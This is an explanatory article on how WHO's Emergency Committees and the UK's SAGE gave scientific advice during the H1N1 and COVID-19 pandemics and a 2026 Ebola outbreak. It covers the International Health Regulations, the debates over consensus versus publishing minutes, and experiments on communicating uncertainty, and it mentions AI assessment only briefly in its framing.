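# Emergency scientific advice in the H1N1 and COVID-19 pandemics, and what it teaches bodies that assess AI

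## How governments and WHO get scientific advice in a health emergency

Emergency scientific advice is the judgement that experts give a government or an international body during a crisis. In public health, the main international body that receives it is the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health. The two largest tests of such advice this century were the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009–10 and the COVID-19 pandemic that began in 2020. In both, officials asked scientists how dangerous a new virus was, how far it would spread and what to do about it, and wanted answers within days or weeks. Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar requests about sudden rises in what AI systems can do and about incidents in which they cause harm.

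Most scientific assessment is deliberately slow. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, spends years on each round of reports, works mostly from published papers and sends its drafts out for repeated comment. WHO's review of H1N1, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), took outside experts about a year. They heard many hours of testimony in Geneva, read hundreds of documents and circulated draft conclusions before finishing. The advisers whose work they examined had far less time. WHO began choosing an expert committee on 24 April 2009, and the committee met the following afternoon.

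Emergency advisers also work from data that nobody has reviewed. On 17 May 2026 WHO declared an emergency because the Bundibugyo virus, one of several that cause Ebola, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and had reached Uganda. The declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), listed eight laboratory-confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections. It inferred that the outbreak was potentially much larger than the count, because eight of 13 early samples had tested positive and two patients with no apparent link to each other had turned up in Uganda's capital within a day. WHO corrected the declaration the same day, because a case it had listed as confirmed in Kinshasa had tested negative. The outbreak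 did prove to be much larger. By 24 November the DRC had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

Governments do not wait for scientific advice before they act. In April 2009, Mexico was closing schools around its capital at about the time WHO was picking its experts, and some countries cancelled flights to Mexico or halted trade. If an adviser holds back until the data improve, officials still make choices like these, but with less help.

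### The International Health Regulations

WHO acts under the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on how states report health threats and how WHO responds. The first version dates from 1951. The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, showed that the rules were outdated, and in 2005 states rewrote them to cover any event that could spread disease across borders. The new text came into force in 2007, so H1N1 was its first major test. Today 197 states are parties to the IHR.

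Every state keeps a national focal point that WHO can reach at any hour. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. WHO can also ask a state to verify a rumour or news story, and the state then has 24 hours to give a first reply. Such requests played a part at the start of both pandemics. In April 2009 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, noticed local press reports of a respiratory outbreak in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in the Mexican state of Veracruz. When PAHO asked, Mexico confirmed the outbreak and said that it might be an international emergency. China's message of 3 January 2020 about pneumonia cases of unknown cause was also a reply to a WHO request, according to the head of WHO's IHR secretariat, Dolea (2023), in *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*.

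The formal alarm under the IHR is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and be one that may require a coordinated international response. Since September 2025 WHO has also had a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. A PHEIC leads to temporary recommendations, which are non-binding, time-limited advice on matters such as surveillance, treatment and travel. It does not let WHO order states to do anything.

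By mid-2023, WHO had convened expert committees for ten events and declared seven of them PHEICs, by Dolea's count. It did not declare one for the MERS coronavirus, yellow fever or a 2018 Ebola outbreak in the DRC's Équateur province.

### How an Emergency Committee works

An Emergency Committee of experts advises on a PHEIC and exists only for that event. WHO's Director-General, the organisation's elected head, convenes it after WHO staff have verified the reports and carried out a rapid risk assessment. Dolea says that staff now always consider during this assessment whether the event should go to a committee.

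The Director-General also consults the country where the event is happening. If both think it is a PHEIC, the IHR require the committee's views only on what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether it is a PHEIC. Even so, for 17 years Directors-General waited for a committee to meet before declaring a PHEIC. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General since 2017, declared one over Ebola in May 2026 without waiting. He told reporters that he had consulted the health ministers of both affected countries and that action was urgently needed (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days after his declaration and agreed with it.

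The Director-General appoints experts to a standing roster, and every state may have one expert of its own added, as WHO's *IHR Expert Roster* explains. For each event, the Director-General chooses committee members from this roster and WHO's other expert panels, considering the expertise needed and geographical balance. At least one member should be a nominee of an affected state. Didier Houssin of France chaired the COVID-19 committee, which had 18 members and 12 advisers. The members included John Mackenzie, an Australian specialist in tropical infectious diseases who had chaired the H1N1 committee. The advisers included Dirk Glaesser of the UN's tourism organisation, a sign of how closely these decisions affect travel and trade. Before every meeting, WHO checks each person for conflicts of interest and settles the terms of confidentiality. It now publishes the members' names, which it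 withheld during H1N1.

The committee then receives an agenda, the available information on the event and any recommendations the Director-General is considering. It elects its own chair and meets by video. The affected state may present its views but may not ask for a postponement. In January 2020 China presented on the first day, and Japan, South Korea and Thailand, which had reported cases by then, joined on the second.

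WHO asks the members only whether the event is a PHEIC, whether an existing PHEIC has ended, and which temporary recommendations to issue, change or drop. They answer in a short report to the Director-General. An earlier review of the IHR during COVID-19 urged WHO not to require consensus, and Dolea says the report now sets out members' differing views without naming who holds them.

The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. Under the IHR, the Director-General must consider the committee's advice along with four other things: information from the affected state, a decision chart annexed to the IHR, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with traffic. Some of these involve diplomacy and trade as much as epidemiology, which is a fair reason to leave the decision to someone who answers to WHO's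 member states. A committee may also be unable to give agreed advice. In July 2022 the experts on mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, could not reach a consensus, and Tedros declared a PHEIC himself. Directors-General usually accept the committee's advice, as they did on polio in 2014, on the new coronavirus in January 2020 and at the first mpox meeting in June 2022.

Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. They can differ by country. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) has one set for the two affected states, another for their land neighbours and a third for all other states. States may adopt stricter measures within limits, but they must give WHO their reasons if those measures significantly disrupt international traffic.

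The speed of this process varies a good deal. The dates in the table come from Dolea for the emergencies up to 2022, from WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* for the later mpox outbreak, and from WHO for Ebola.

| Event | Committee first met | PHEIC declared | First temporary recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 |
| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 |
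| Mpox, 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 23 July 2022 |
| Mpox, 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 19 August 2024 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo) | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 22 May 2026 |

Later rounds are almost as fast. The Ebola committee's second meeting, on 18 August 2026, lasted five hours, and new recommendations followed six days later, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

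### National advisers and regulators

WHO makes recommendations, but governments decide whether to close schools or buy vaccines, and they have their own advisers. In the United Kingdom, the central advisory body in a crisis is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which officials assemble anew for each emergency. According to Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, part of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, SAGE gives decision-makers across the UK a single source of scientific advice but does not make or carry out policy. Before 2020, the government had typically used SAGE for short, self-contained emergencies. For COVID-19, SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists took part in or contributed to its work. It also received analysis from specialist sub-groups, including SPI-M-O, which modelled the epidemic.

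Two officials chaired SAGE and took its advice to ministers. Patrick Vallance chaired every meeting. As Government Chief Scientific Adviser, he advised the Prime Minister and Cabinet on science. Chris Whitty, an epidemiologist and infectious-disease physician, co-chaired because the emergency concerned health. He was Chief Medical Officer for England and so the government's principal medical adviser. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy, and each has its own Chief Medical Officer.

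The United States relies more on a permanent agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of the federal health department. The CDC runs laboratories and disease surveillance and also issues public health guidance, so it produces much of the evidence as well as much of the advice. Early in the H1N1 pandemic, in mid-April 2009, CDC scientists examined samples from two children in southern California and identified an influenza virus that nobody had found before in humans or animals. On 23 April, separate analyses in Canada and the United States showed that the virus making people ill in Mexico was genetically identical to the one found in California.

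Medicines regulators judge whether the benefits of a particular product outweigh its risks. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), scientific committees assess medicines for the European Union and make recommendations, and the European Commission grants the licences. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), an agency of the UK health department, both assesses and licenses medicines. Both regulators keep monitoring a product once it is in use and investigate safety signals, which are reports that suggest a harm before anyone has established the cause. Health ministries and their vaccination advisers, not the regulators, determine who should be offered a licensed vaccine.

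### H1N1, April 2009 to August 2010

During the H1N1 pandemic, WHO used two alert systems at once, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and an older six-phase scale for pandemic influenza. UN News' *Ban stresses preparedness as UN declares global flu pandemic* (2009) reports that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon described the scale's top phase as a formal statement about geographic spread.

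- 12 April 2009: PAHO asks Mexico about the outbreak in La Gloria, and Mexico confirms it.
- 25 April: The Emergency Committee meets for the first time, by teleconference. It finds gaps in the clinical, epidemiological and virological information, as CIDRAP News' *WHO declares public health emergency as US swine flu cases rise* (2009) reported, but still agrees that the outbreak is a PHEIC. Director-General Margaret Chan declares the first one ever. The influenza alert stays at phase 3.
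- 27 April: With new cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom, the committee meets again and Chan raises the alert to phase 4.
- 29 April: Chan raises it to phase 5.
- 11 June: After the committee's fourth meeting Chan moves to phase 6, a pandemic. By then 74 countries have reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases.
- 10 August 2010: After another committee meeting, WHO announces that the pandemic is over, as PAHO's *WHO Declares H1N1 Pandemic Over, Urges Continued Influenza Vigilance* (2010) reported. Laboratories have confirmed about 18,500 deaths. The true toll could be significantly higher, since many people died without a test.

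Chan moved to phase 5 after "several expert consultations" (Chan 2009, *WHO Director-General*) but without a new committee meeting. The committee's second meeting was on 27 April and WHO's *Statements* dates the third to 5 June, so she acted between the two. Respiratory Therapy reported that on the day she declared the pandemic, she spoke of a demand for advice "in the midst of limited data and considerable scientific uncertainty".

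### COVID-19, January 2020 to May 2023

- 3 January 2020: China replies to WHO's request about the pneumonia cases.
- 22 January: SAGE holds its first meeting on the virus, as a precaution.
- 22–23 January: The Emergency Committee meets over two days. Its members disagree at first, then advise that the outbreak is not yet a PHEIC. Tedros accepts the advice.
- 30 January: The committee meets again and advises that it is one. Tedros declares the PHEIC and issues temporary recommendations.
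- 11 March: Tedros calls COVID-19 a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the IHR at the time.
- 31 May 2021: The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, agrees that he may go on issuing temporary recommendations, which would otherwise have reached the IHR's time limit.
- February 2022: SAGE's run of COVID-19 meetings ends.
- 5 May 2023: At its fifteenth meeting the committee advises that the event no longer meets the criteria, and Tedros ends the PHEIC after more than three years.

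### Three views of how to organise the advice

People who have run, studied or criticised these arrangements disagree about how the experts should work. Some want advisers to deliberate in private and give officials one agreed statement, so that the experts can speak frankly and the officials know what the science supports. Others want governments and WHO to publish the advisers' names, interests, minutes and evidence promptly, so that outsiders can find errors and bias in time to correct them. Still others want several expert groups to work on the same question separately, so that officials can see where their answers agree or differ.

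Much of the dispute is about whether privacy helps advisers speak frankly or hides their ties to industry, and whether a single statement conveys uncertainty or obscures it. People also disagree about whether an emergency leaves time for rival groups of advisers, which arrangement best withstands political pressure on the scientists, and who should be held responsible for a decision that turns out badly.

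## The case for confidential advice and a single agreed view

Officials who favour private deliberation and a single statement argue that ministers in a crisis are badly placed to settle disagreements between scientists. British ministers had to try in 2009, according to Deirdre Hine's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), a review of the UK's response to H1N1 that included interviews with almost 100 people. SAGE was advising in an emergency for the first time, and it relied heavily on modelling, the use of mathematics to estimate how an epidemic will develop. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser presented SAGE's view to the ministers' crisis committee, which then asked the Chief Medical Officer for England for a public health perspective. Ministers ended up resolving differences between the modellers and the epidemiologists.

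Hine thought this was a misuse of the committee, which should have started from settled advice and worked out how to act on it. Government guidance already made the Chief Scientific Adviser responsible for resolving such conflicts, but several of her interviewees said this did not always happen. She recommended a process that would give ministers in all four UK nations a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

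Jonathan Van-Tam, England's Deputy Chief Medical Officer during COVID-19, put the argument more bluntly in evidence that Hallett quotes. He said that if the two senior advisers gave a prime minister a range of opinions, the prime minister would inevitably ask which one to listen to. The decision would then rest on "one person's view" rather than on a position that many specialists had discussed and tested. Chris Whitty described SAGE's advice as a "single integrated view of the science provided by multiple disciplines", accompanied by the spread of opinion around it where necessary.

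Speed matters too. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which ran SAGE's secretariat, said that Whitty and Patrick Vallance often went straight from SAGE to COBR, the government's crisis committee. In its closing submissions to the COVID-19 Inquiry, it argued that fuller minutes would take longer to write and that ministers would be no more likely to read them.

The argument for privacy is that scientists speak more freely when nobody outside can quote them, and that outsiders find it harder to lobby or threaten them. In 2009, WHO withheld the names of its committee's members, saying it wanted to protect them from outside influence. SAGE's minutes did not attribute comments to individuals, and GO-Science asked participants not to discuss the meetings in public, partly so that ministers would hear the advice before the media did. GO-Science also cites a press survey from late 2021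 in which three-quarters of respondents from SAGE and related committees reported significant abuse, in some cases including death threats.

It is harder to show that secrecy improved the advice. Many participants told the Inquiry that debate in SAGE was robust, but for most of the pandemic they knew the government would publish the minutes, a policy GO-Science supported. Their testimony is better evidence for leaving names off comments than for keeping the whole discussion secret.

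### From question to briefing

SAGE's work usually began with a question from the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. At first its civil emergencies staff sent the questions, and from May 2020 a dedicated Covid-19 Taskforce sent them. SAGE also set itself questions, and modellers often brought analyses that nobody had requested. Sub-groups handled specialised work on subjects such as modelling, public behaviour and how the virus spread indoors.

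Graham Medley, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and academic co-chair of the modelling group SPI-M-O, described the weekly routine the group settled into in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023). New data arrived on Monday evening. Teams at several universities then had a day or less to estimate the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

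On Tuesday afternoon the teams compared their answers, often for two hours. If one estimate differed markedly from the rest, the others asked the team that produced it to explain, and that team had often used different data or assumptions. The estimate stayed in unless someone found a reason to exclude it. The group then combined the estimates statistically into a range, such as the 1.2 to 1.5 it gave for the UK in one statement of September 2020. A longer meeting on Wednesday dealt with projections and other questions. The secretariat drafted a consensus statement, the co-chairs corrected it, and SAGE met on Thursday.

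Only SAGE's participants, scientists from universities and government, debated the evidence. Officials from the Treasury, 10 Downing Street and elsewhere attended as observers, who could ask questions and explain what ministers were struggling with. Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence and later SPI-M-O's other co-chair, attended 89 of the 105 meetings. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that her job was to listen to other people's evidence and challenge it as any scientist would.

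Stuart Wainwright, then director of GO-Science, gave evidence at the same hearing as Medley. He said that after each item the chair summed up what he took to be the shared view, and tried again if anyone disagreed. The secretariat wrote the minutes, Vallance and Whitty signed them off, and departments across government received them. The secretariat very rarely sent round a draft for comment, although participants occasionally asked for a correction afterwards. Vallance and Whitty then briefed ministers in person.

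This took a lot of work. Wainwright recalled that the SAGE team grew from five staff before the pandemic to about 80 by the end of April 2020. By April 2022, SAGE had produced or considered more than 1,200 papers. Most of the outside scientists were unpaid.

### Consensus and compromise

McLean told the Inquiry that reaching a consensus was "not the same as reaching a compromise view". If one team put R at 0.8 and another put it at 1.4, they could compromise on 1.1, a figure that neither believed. SPI-M-O would instead report the whole range and, if most of the estimates were above 1, add that R probably was too. The members were agreeing on how uncertain they were, and Medley's test for a statement was that it should be "agreed by all not to be wrong".

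The BBC (2023) reported Whitty's evidence that ministers received a "central view, not a consensus view", that the minutes did not usually reflect differences of opinion, and that ministers mostly relied on spoken briefings. This somewhat weakens Van-Tam's argument, because a prime minister who hears one agreed view no longer has to decide which scientist to believe, but does have to trust two officials to summarise the scientists fairly. Vallance and Whitty seem to have taken care over this, and both said that they explained any disagreement they had with each other, but the arrangement still depends heavily on who holds those two posts.

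Reaching agreement also takes time. Medley estimated that it delayed advice by "at most two calendar days", and Hallett considered the delay worthwhile. Two days can matter when infections are doubling every few days, and the estimate comes from someone who ran the process and supported it. But ministers would have needed some summary of the experts' views anyway, and Medley thought that a document setting out everyone's position would have taken longer.

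### Minority views and confidence ratings

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who sat on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that SAGE and its sub-groups put "too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views". He thought a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers them towards one decision. He added that presenting a majority view as a consensus could look like groupthink, and that minority views did not always reach ministers.

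His complaint is strongest when experts disagree about reasons. A range for R can include an unusual estimate, but a minister who reads it does not learn why one team's answer differs or which future data would show who was right.

Medley replied that he had to keep a committee of academics working together while they competed for grants, publications and data. He said that if he had asked them all to write down their views, he would have received 20 bullet points full of nuances, and the meetings would have dwelt on differences. He conceded that he was speaking as the person running the committee, and that the Inquiry should ask the recipients whether the statements had worked.

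Ministers had other ways to hear about disagreement. Vallance and Whitty tried to convey the range of opinion when they spoke to ministers, and the observers heard the debate directly. Hallett was only partly persuaded. A spoken briefing helps only those who hear it or see a note of it, and she found it unclear whether officials felt able to dispute the minutes.

SAGE could have given a single agreed view and noted serious disagreements without listing every opinion. Scotland's COVID-19 advisory group normally gave agreed written advice but said when it had no consensus, and the Welsh advisers did the same. Before COVID-19, Hine had described government guidance that encouraged unified advice "with space for dissent to be recorded", and she thought that a variety of views could suit a finely balanced choice. Wainwright said that SAGE tried to reflect different interpretations in its minutes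 but may not always have succeeded. A sentence or two on each serious disagreement would have taken little time and met much of Woolhouse's objection.

The H1N1 record also gives reason to doubt that privacy alone brings out disagreement. In July 2009 the UK issued a worst-case planning figure of 65,000 deaths. The Chief Medical Officer for England took care to tell journalists that this was not a forecast, but the impression spread that it was. By 18 March 2010 the known toll was 457. Some of Hine's interviewees objected that the planners had made the overall scenario extremely unlikely by combining the most pessimistic value for every quantity. Key individuals told her they doubted the figures' usefulness. Yet as far as she could tell, nobody had argued persuasively for alternative scenarios at SAGE or at the ministers' committee.

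With confidence ratings, an agreed text can still express doubt. SAGE began formally grading statements as high, medium or low confidence at its fourth meeting, on 4 February 2020. In an example GO-Science gives from 17 September 2020, the minutes recorded with high confidence that hospital admissions were rising, and with moderate confidence that R was higher than the latest estimates, which did not yet fully reflect the reopening of schools. They also noted that testing delays had made the estimates less certain than usual, and that two infection surveys unaffected by those delays showed the same rapid increase.

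Hallett found that SAGE did this only occasionally, and Whitty agreed that it should have been more disciplined from the beginning. Even well-kept ratings can be ambiguous, because "low confidence" may mean that everyone thinks the data are poor or that the experts are split. Ministers could deal with poor data by paying for a survey, but if the experts are split, ministers need to know what each side thinks.

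### Who took part

A consensus is worth more when the people who reach it have different training and work in different places. In January 2020 Vallance and Whitty drew up SAGE's first list of invitees with the secretariat and looked for people with experience of earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance acknowledged that there was a tendency to appoint experts who were already known and that this put diversity at risk.

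Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, which he thought made its advice less robust. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science group, said organisers had no time for a systematic search in the early months. Only people who could free themselves from their jobs and home commitments could contribute much.

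Whitty warned that a committee representing every possible group would be impossibly large and leave less opportunity for debate. Wainwright doubted that more experts would have made a difference in the early stages. Both may be right about the number of people in a meeting, but Danon's point was about which institutions those people came from, and organisers can change that without making the committee bigger.

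Hallett recommended that GO-Science keep a register of experts from across the UK who are willing to serve in different kinds of emergency, and refresh it regularly through open calls for applications. The UK Government (2026) replied in March that GO-Science already had a register and would overhaul its selection processes during the year. It treated open calls only as a "longer-term ambition", citing how many people might apply and the work of assessing them. It also pointed out that no register can cover every emergency in advance.

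The reply leaves out the part of the recommendation most likely to change who gets invited. Wainwright told the Inquiry that organisers usually had a starting list of experts for each major risk, so a list alone does not stop them relying on people they know. A more practical promise was to review participants' terms by 2027, with guidance on when to compensate employers whose staff spend long periods on SAGE. That could help with the problem Yardley described.

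### Commissions and feedback

Advisers who work in private depend on officials to ask sensible questions, and during COVID-19 the questions were often poor. Vallance said some were too detailed for the available evidence, and that SPI-M-O became overwhelmed by requests to model very specific policies. Other groups received questions that were too broad or vague, and had to spend time clarifying them. Departments also bypassed SAGE and went directly to its sub-groups. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the group on environmental transmission, recalled deadlines that were almost impossible to meet. Whitty thought a central clearing house, with senior scientists and policymakers sorting the requests, would have helped.

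Advisers also lacked a clear account of what the government wanted to achieve. John Edmunds, a modeller on SPI-M-O, said that the group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because he did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Woolhouse repeatedly raised the harm that restrictions might do to the economy, education and mental health. Assessing that harm was outside SPI-M-O's remit and expertise, but no official could tell him who was responsible for it. Medley agreed with him completely. Officials had assured Medley that someone was doing the work, but he never learned who.

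Things improved once GO-Science and the Taskforce began to sort and track requests in the summer of 2020. From December the Taskforce's leader attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave the modellers a better idea of which policies were conceivable. GO-Science's best example is the plan for leaving lockdown in early 2021. The government asked for the scientific basis of a gradual reopening. The advisers knew what it was trying to achieve, so they could tell it that each step would need about five weeks to see how infections responded before the next one.

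Very little information came back from ministers to the scientists. Vallance and Whitty did not tell SAGE what ministers had discussed, which helped to keep political pressure away from the scientists but also left them unable to tell whether their work had been useful. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said that its advice often seemed to vanish into a "black hole", and Yardley called its effect on decisions "almost entirely a matter of guesswork". Vallance accepted that he and Whitty could have reported back better. They could have told a sub-group how they had used its paper without disclosing what ministers said about it.

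### The Inquiry's judgement

Hallett concluded that the consensus mechanism was, on balance, effective. She thought it strengthened and broadened the advice, and spared ministers from weighing the complex, competing opinions of individual experts. She also thought recording every variant of opinion would have been unrealistic in a fast-moving crisis. Her judgement is reasonable, but it rests mostly on testimony from people who ran or served on these committees, and SAGE did not try another method alongside consensus for comparison.

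Hallett's proposals keep the single statement but make it more informative. She says minutes should state how confident the group is and explain the main uncertainties and their causes. Advisers should offer a range of options and leave the choice to ministers. Governments should send requests through one clear channel, screen and track them, tell advisers what the strategy is, and have lead officials report back on how they used the advice. Hallett did not ask SAGE to set out minority opinions, so ministers might still not hear the dissenters' case.

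## The case for publishing names, minutes and evidence

A large part of the case for publication is that scientists outside SAGE may put a minority view to ministers when the minutes leave it out, but only if they can see what the group has advised. An emergency committee contains a small share of the people who know the subject, and it often works from unreviewed drafts. LSE's *Between science and policy* (2020) presents openness as a way to get wider peer review of SAGE's evidence and to let outsiders judge whether the group has suitable members.

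England's second national lockdown shows what can go wrong when the evidence comes out late. At a press conference with Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, on 31 October 2020, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty presented modelling that included a scenario of 4,000 deaths a day. The government released the underlying data three days later, and critics objected that the data were out of date. Ed Humpherson of the Office for Statistics Regulation warned Vallance that a lack of timely information could confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics. The modellers had meant such scenarios to describe the worst that could realistically happen, but Hallett recounts that the press and some politicians attacked them for making false predictions. If the government had released the papers first, other modellers could have spotted the old data before the press conference.

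People also have a claim to know why their government is restricting their lives. The UK had never had restrictions like those of 2020, and Hallett thought compliance depended on public trust and on people clearly understanding the reasons for the restrictions. John Edmunds, the SPI-M-O modeller, said secrecy leads to speculation, which makes people distrust how the government makes policy and what it intends. Anthony Costello, a professor of global health at University College London, recalled that everything was at first "shrouded in secrecy", even as ministers assured the public that they were following the science.

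Most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication, according to Hallett, and its chairs came to agree. In July 2020 Vallance told a House of Lords committee that it was "definitely a mistake" not to have been more open from the outset, and Whitty called the secrecy an "error", as Research Professional News' *Questions raised over transparency and next steps for Scientific Advisory Group* reported. Vallance later told the Inquiry that the government should have published SAGE's minutes and papers from the beginning. Both men had faced a lot of criticism by July, which may have influenced what they said, but they had run SAGE both with and without publication and preferred to publish.

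### How SAGE opened up

Before COVID-19, the UK government released SAGE's papers only after an emergency had ended, as it acknowledged in *The Government’s Response to the Science and Technology Committee report* (2021). In 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called SAGE's workings "unnecessarily secretive" and said the group had too little contact with other scientists, according to Research Professional News' *Concerns over lack of transparency in UK science advice during emergencies*.

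Officials nevertheless kept to the old practice in early 2020. Vallance told the Inquiry that they were also concerned about security and wanted ministers to be able to consider their options in confidence. The Cabinet Office, not the scientists, decided whether to publish the minutes. The government's infrastructure security advisers had recommended withholding names to protect participants from threats and lobbying. Whitty told MPs in April that this advice came from SAGE's role in security emergencies, and that he and Vallance did not object in principle to releasing the names. The government also withheld the membership of the modelling group SPI-M, which had been public before the pandemic.

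SAGE then opened in stages:

- 20 March 2020: The government publishes the first collection of SAGE papers. A second follows on 30 March.
- 4 May: It publishes the names of participants who have given permission, which is all but two of them.
- 19 May: MPs write that 92 of 120 SAGE papers remain unpublished, as Research Professional News' *Science and Technology Committee inquiry calls for a better distinction* reported.
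- 29 May: The government publishes the minutes of every meeting so far. From then on, it routinely releases minutes and papers within two weeks of a meeting, unless ministers are still considering the policy or national security is at stake.
- 30 April 2021: The total reaches 684 papers and minutes.

Outsiders could not read any of SAGE's minutes until more than two months into the first lockdown. The delay made it hard to assess even the evidence that was public. Other scientists could read and criticise Imperial College London's modelling report of 16 March 2020, which was widely credited with changing the government's course, but they could not tell what else SAGE had considered. LSE complained that the initial list of names mixed core participants with people who had attended only occasionally, so it gave little idea of who had shaped the advice.

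The secretariat needed authors' permission to publish their papers, and Whitty was reluctant to release drafts that had not been peer reviewed. Academics normally wait for review, which is sensible in ordinary research, but ministers were already using these drafts to make decisions. The secretariat also became much faster at publishing. SAGE met on 18 February 2021, and four days later the government published the minutes and 19 papers together with its plan for leaving lockdown, so anyone could compare the plan with the science that day.

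### What stayed closed

The government did not publish the advice that Vallance and Whitty gave directly to the Prime Minister and to COBR. The Commons committee asked for it in January 2021. The government replied in May that such advice might need to stay confidential so that advisers could speak frankly, and that it did not normally disclose discussions in Cabinet committees. Whitty gave evidence that ministers relied mostly on spoken briefings, so this left a sizeable gap in the record. The minutes show what SAGE concluded, but not how Vallance and Whitty explained it or which doubts they stressed.

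The economic advice was a larger omission. Hallett found that economic considerations weighed heavily in the decisions to ease restrictions in England in the summer of 2020 and to relax social distancing guidance. The public could read the scientific papers but not the economic advice, which may have given the mistaken impression that ministers were acting on science alone. It also meant that SAGE's scientists were publicly criticised for their advice while the Treasury's economists mostly were not.

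The Treasury's work would have benefited from outside scrutiny. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that it had not been possible to model the overall cost of a lockdown in any meaningful way. In September 2020 a briefing for the Chancellor, the UK's finance minister, described a proposed short lockdown as "catastrophic" but included no analysis of what would happen to the economy without one. Angela McLean found "very substantial flaws" in one Treasury model, which she happened to see while working inside government but which university economists had no chance to examine.

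MPs asked the government to urgently publish its advice on the economic and social effects of restrictions. The government pointed to an analysis it had released on 30 November 2020, along with public statistics and outside forecasts, but did not promise to release the advice itself. The November analysis did not estimate what particular restrictions would cost, because officials considered the uncertainty too great. SAGE's modellers also faced great uncertainty, but they published their estimates as ranges.

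### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

Hallett compared the different choices that the other UK governments made. Scotland's COVID-19 advisory group put a short summary of each meeting online from the start, but published full minutes only from 2 November 2020, when it also began to release the earlier ones. All but two of its advice papers to ministers stayed private. Wales published nearly all of its technical advisers' documents from May 2020. Rob Orford, who led the Welsh group, admitted that its minutes were "not perfect" because the secretariat was overstretched and lacked specialist training.

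Northern Ireland's advisory system was the most closed. Its advisory group, the Strategic Intelligence Group, did not publish its minutes or send them to the Executive Committee, the ministers who jointly govern there. Arlene Foster, then First Minister, said that neither the group's membership nor its work was transparent. Michelle O'Neill, her deputy, told the Inquiry she was still unsure whether her briefings gave officials' own reading of SAGE's advice or the views of their counterparts elsewhere in the UK. Hallett found no evidence that ministers had asked for the papers, so they share some of the blame. Publication would have given them the minutes without their having to ask.

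This comparison shows that a small administration can publish most of its advice during an emergency if it accepts some untidy minutes. It cannot show whether openness led to better decisions, because the four governments differed in too many other ways.

### Experiments on openness and trust

Officials sometimes worry that people will lose faith in experts who admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

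The researchers pooled the four experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21. In the experiment on immigration statistics, people's prior attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

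The team also ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the 3.9% rate considered the figure less certain, but the researchers found no effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. But the respondents already thought well of the statisticians, and people who distrust the government might react differently.

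*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source. These results are averages, and some people may still react badly. In earlier studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite.

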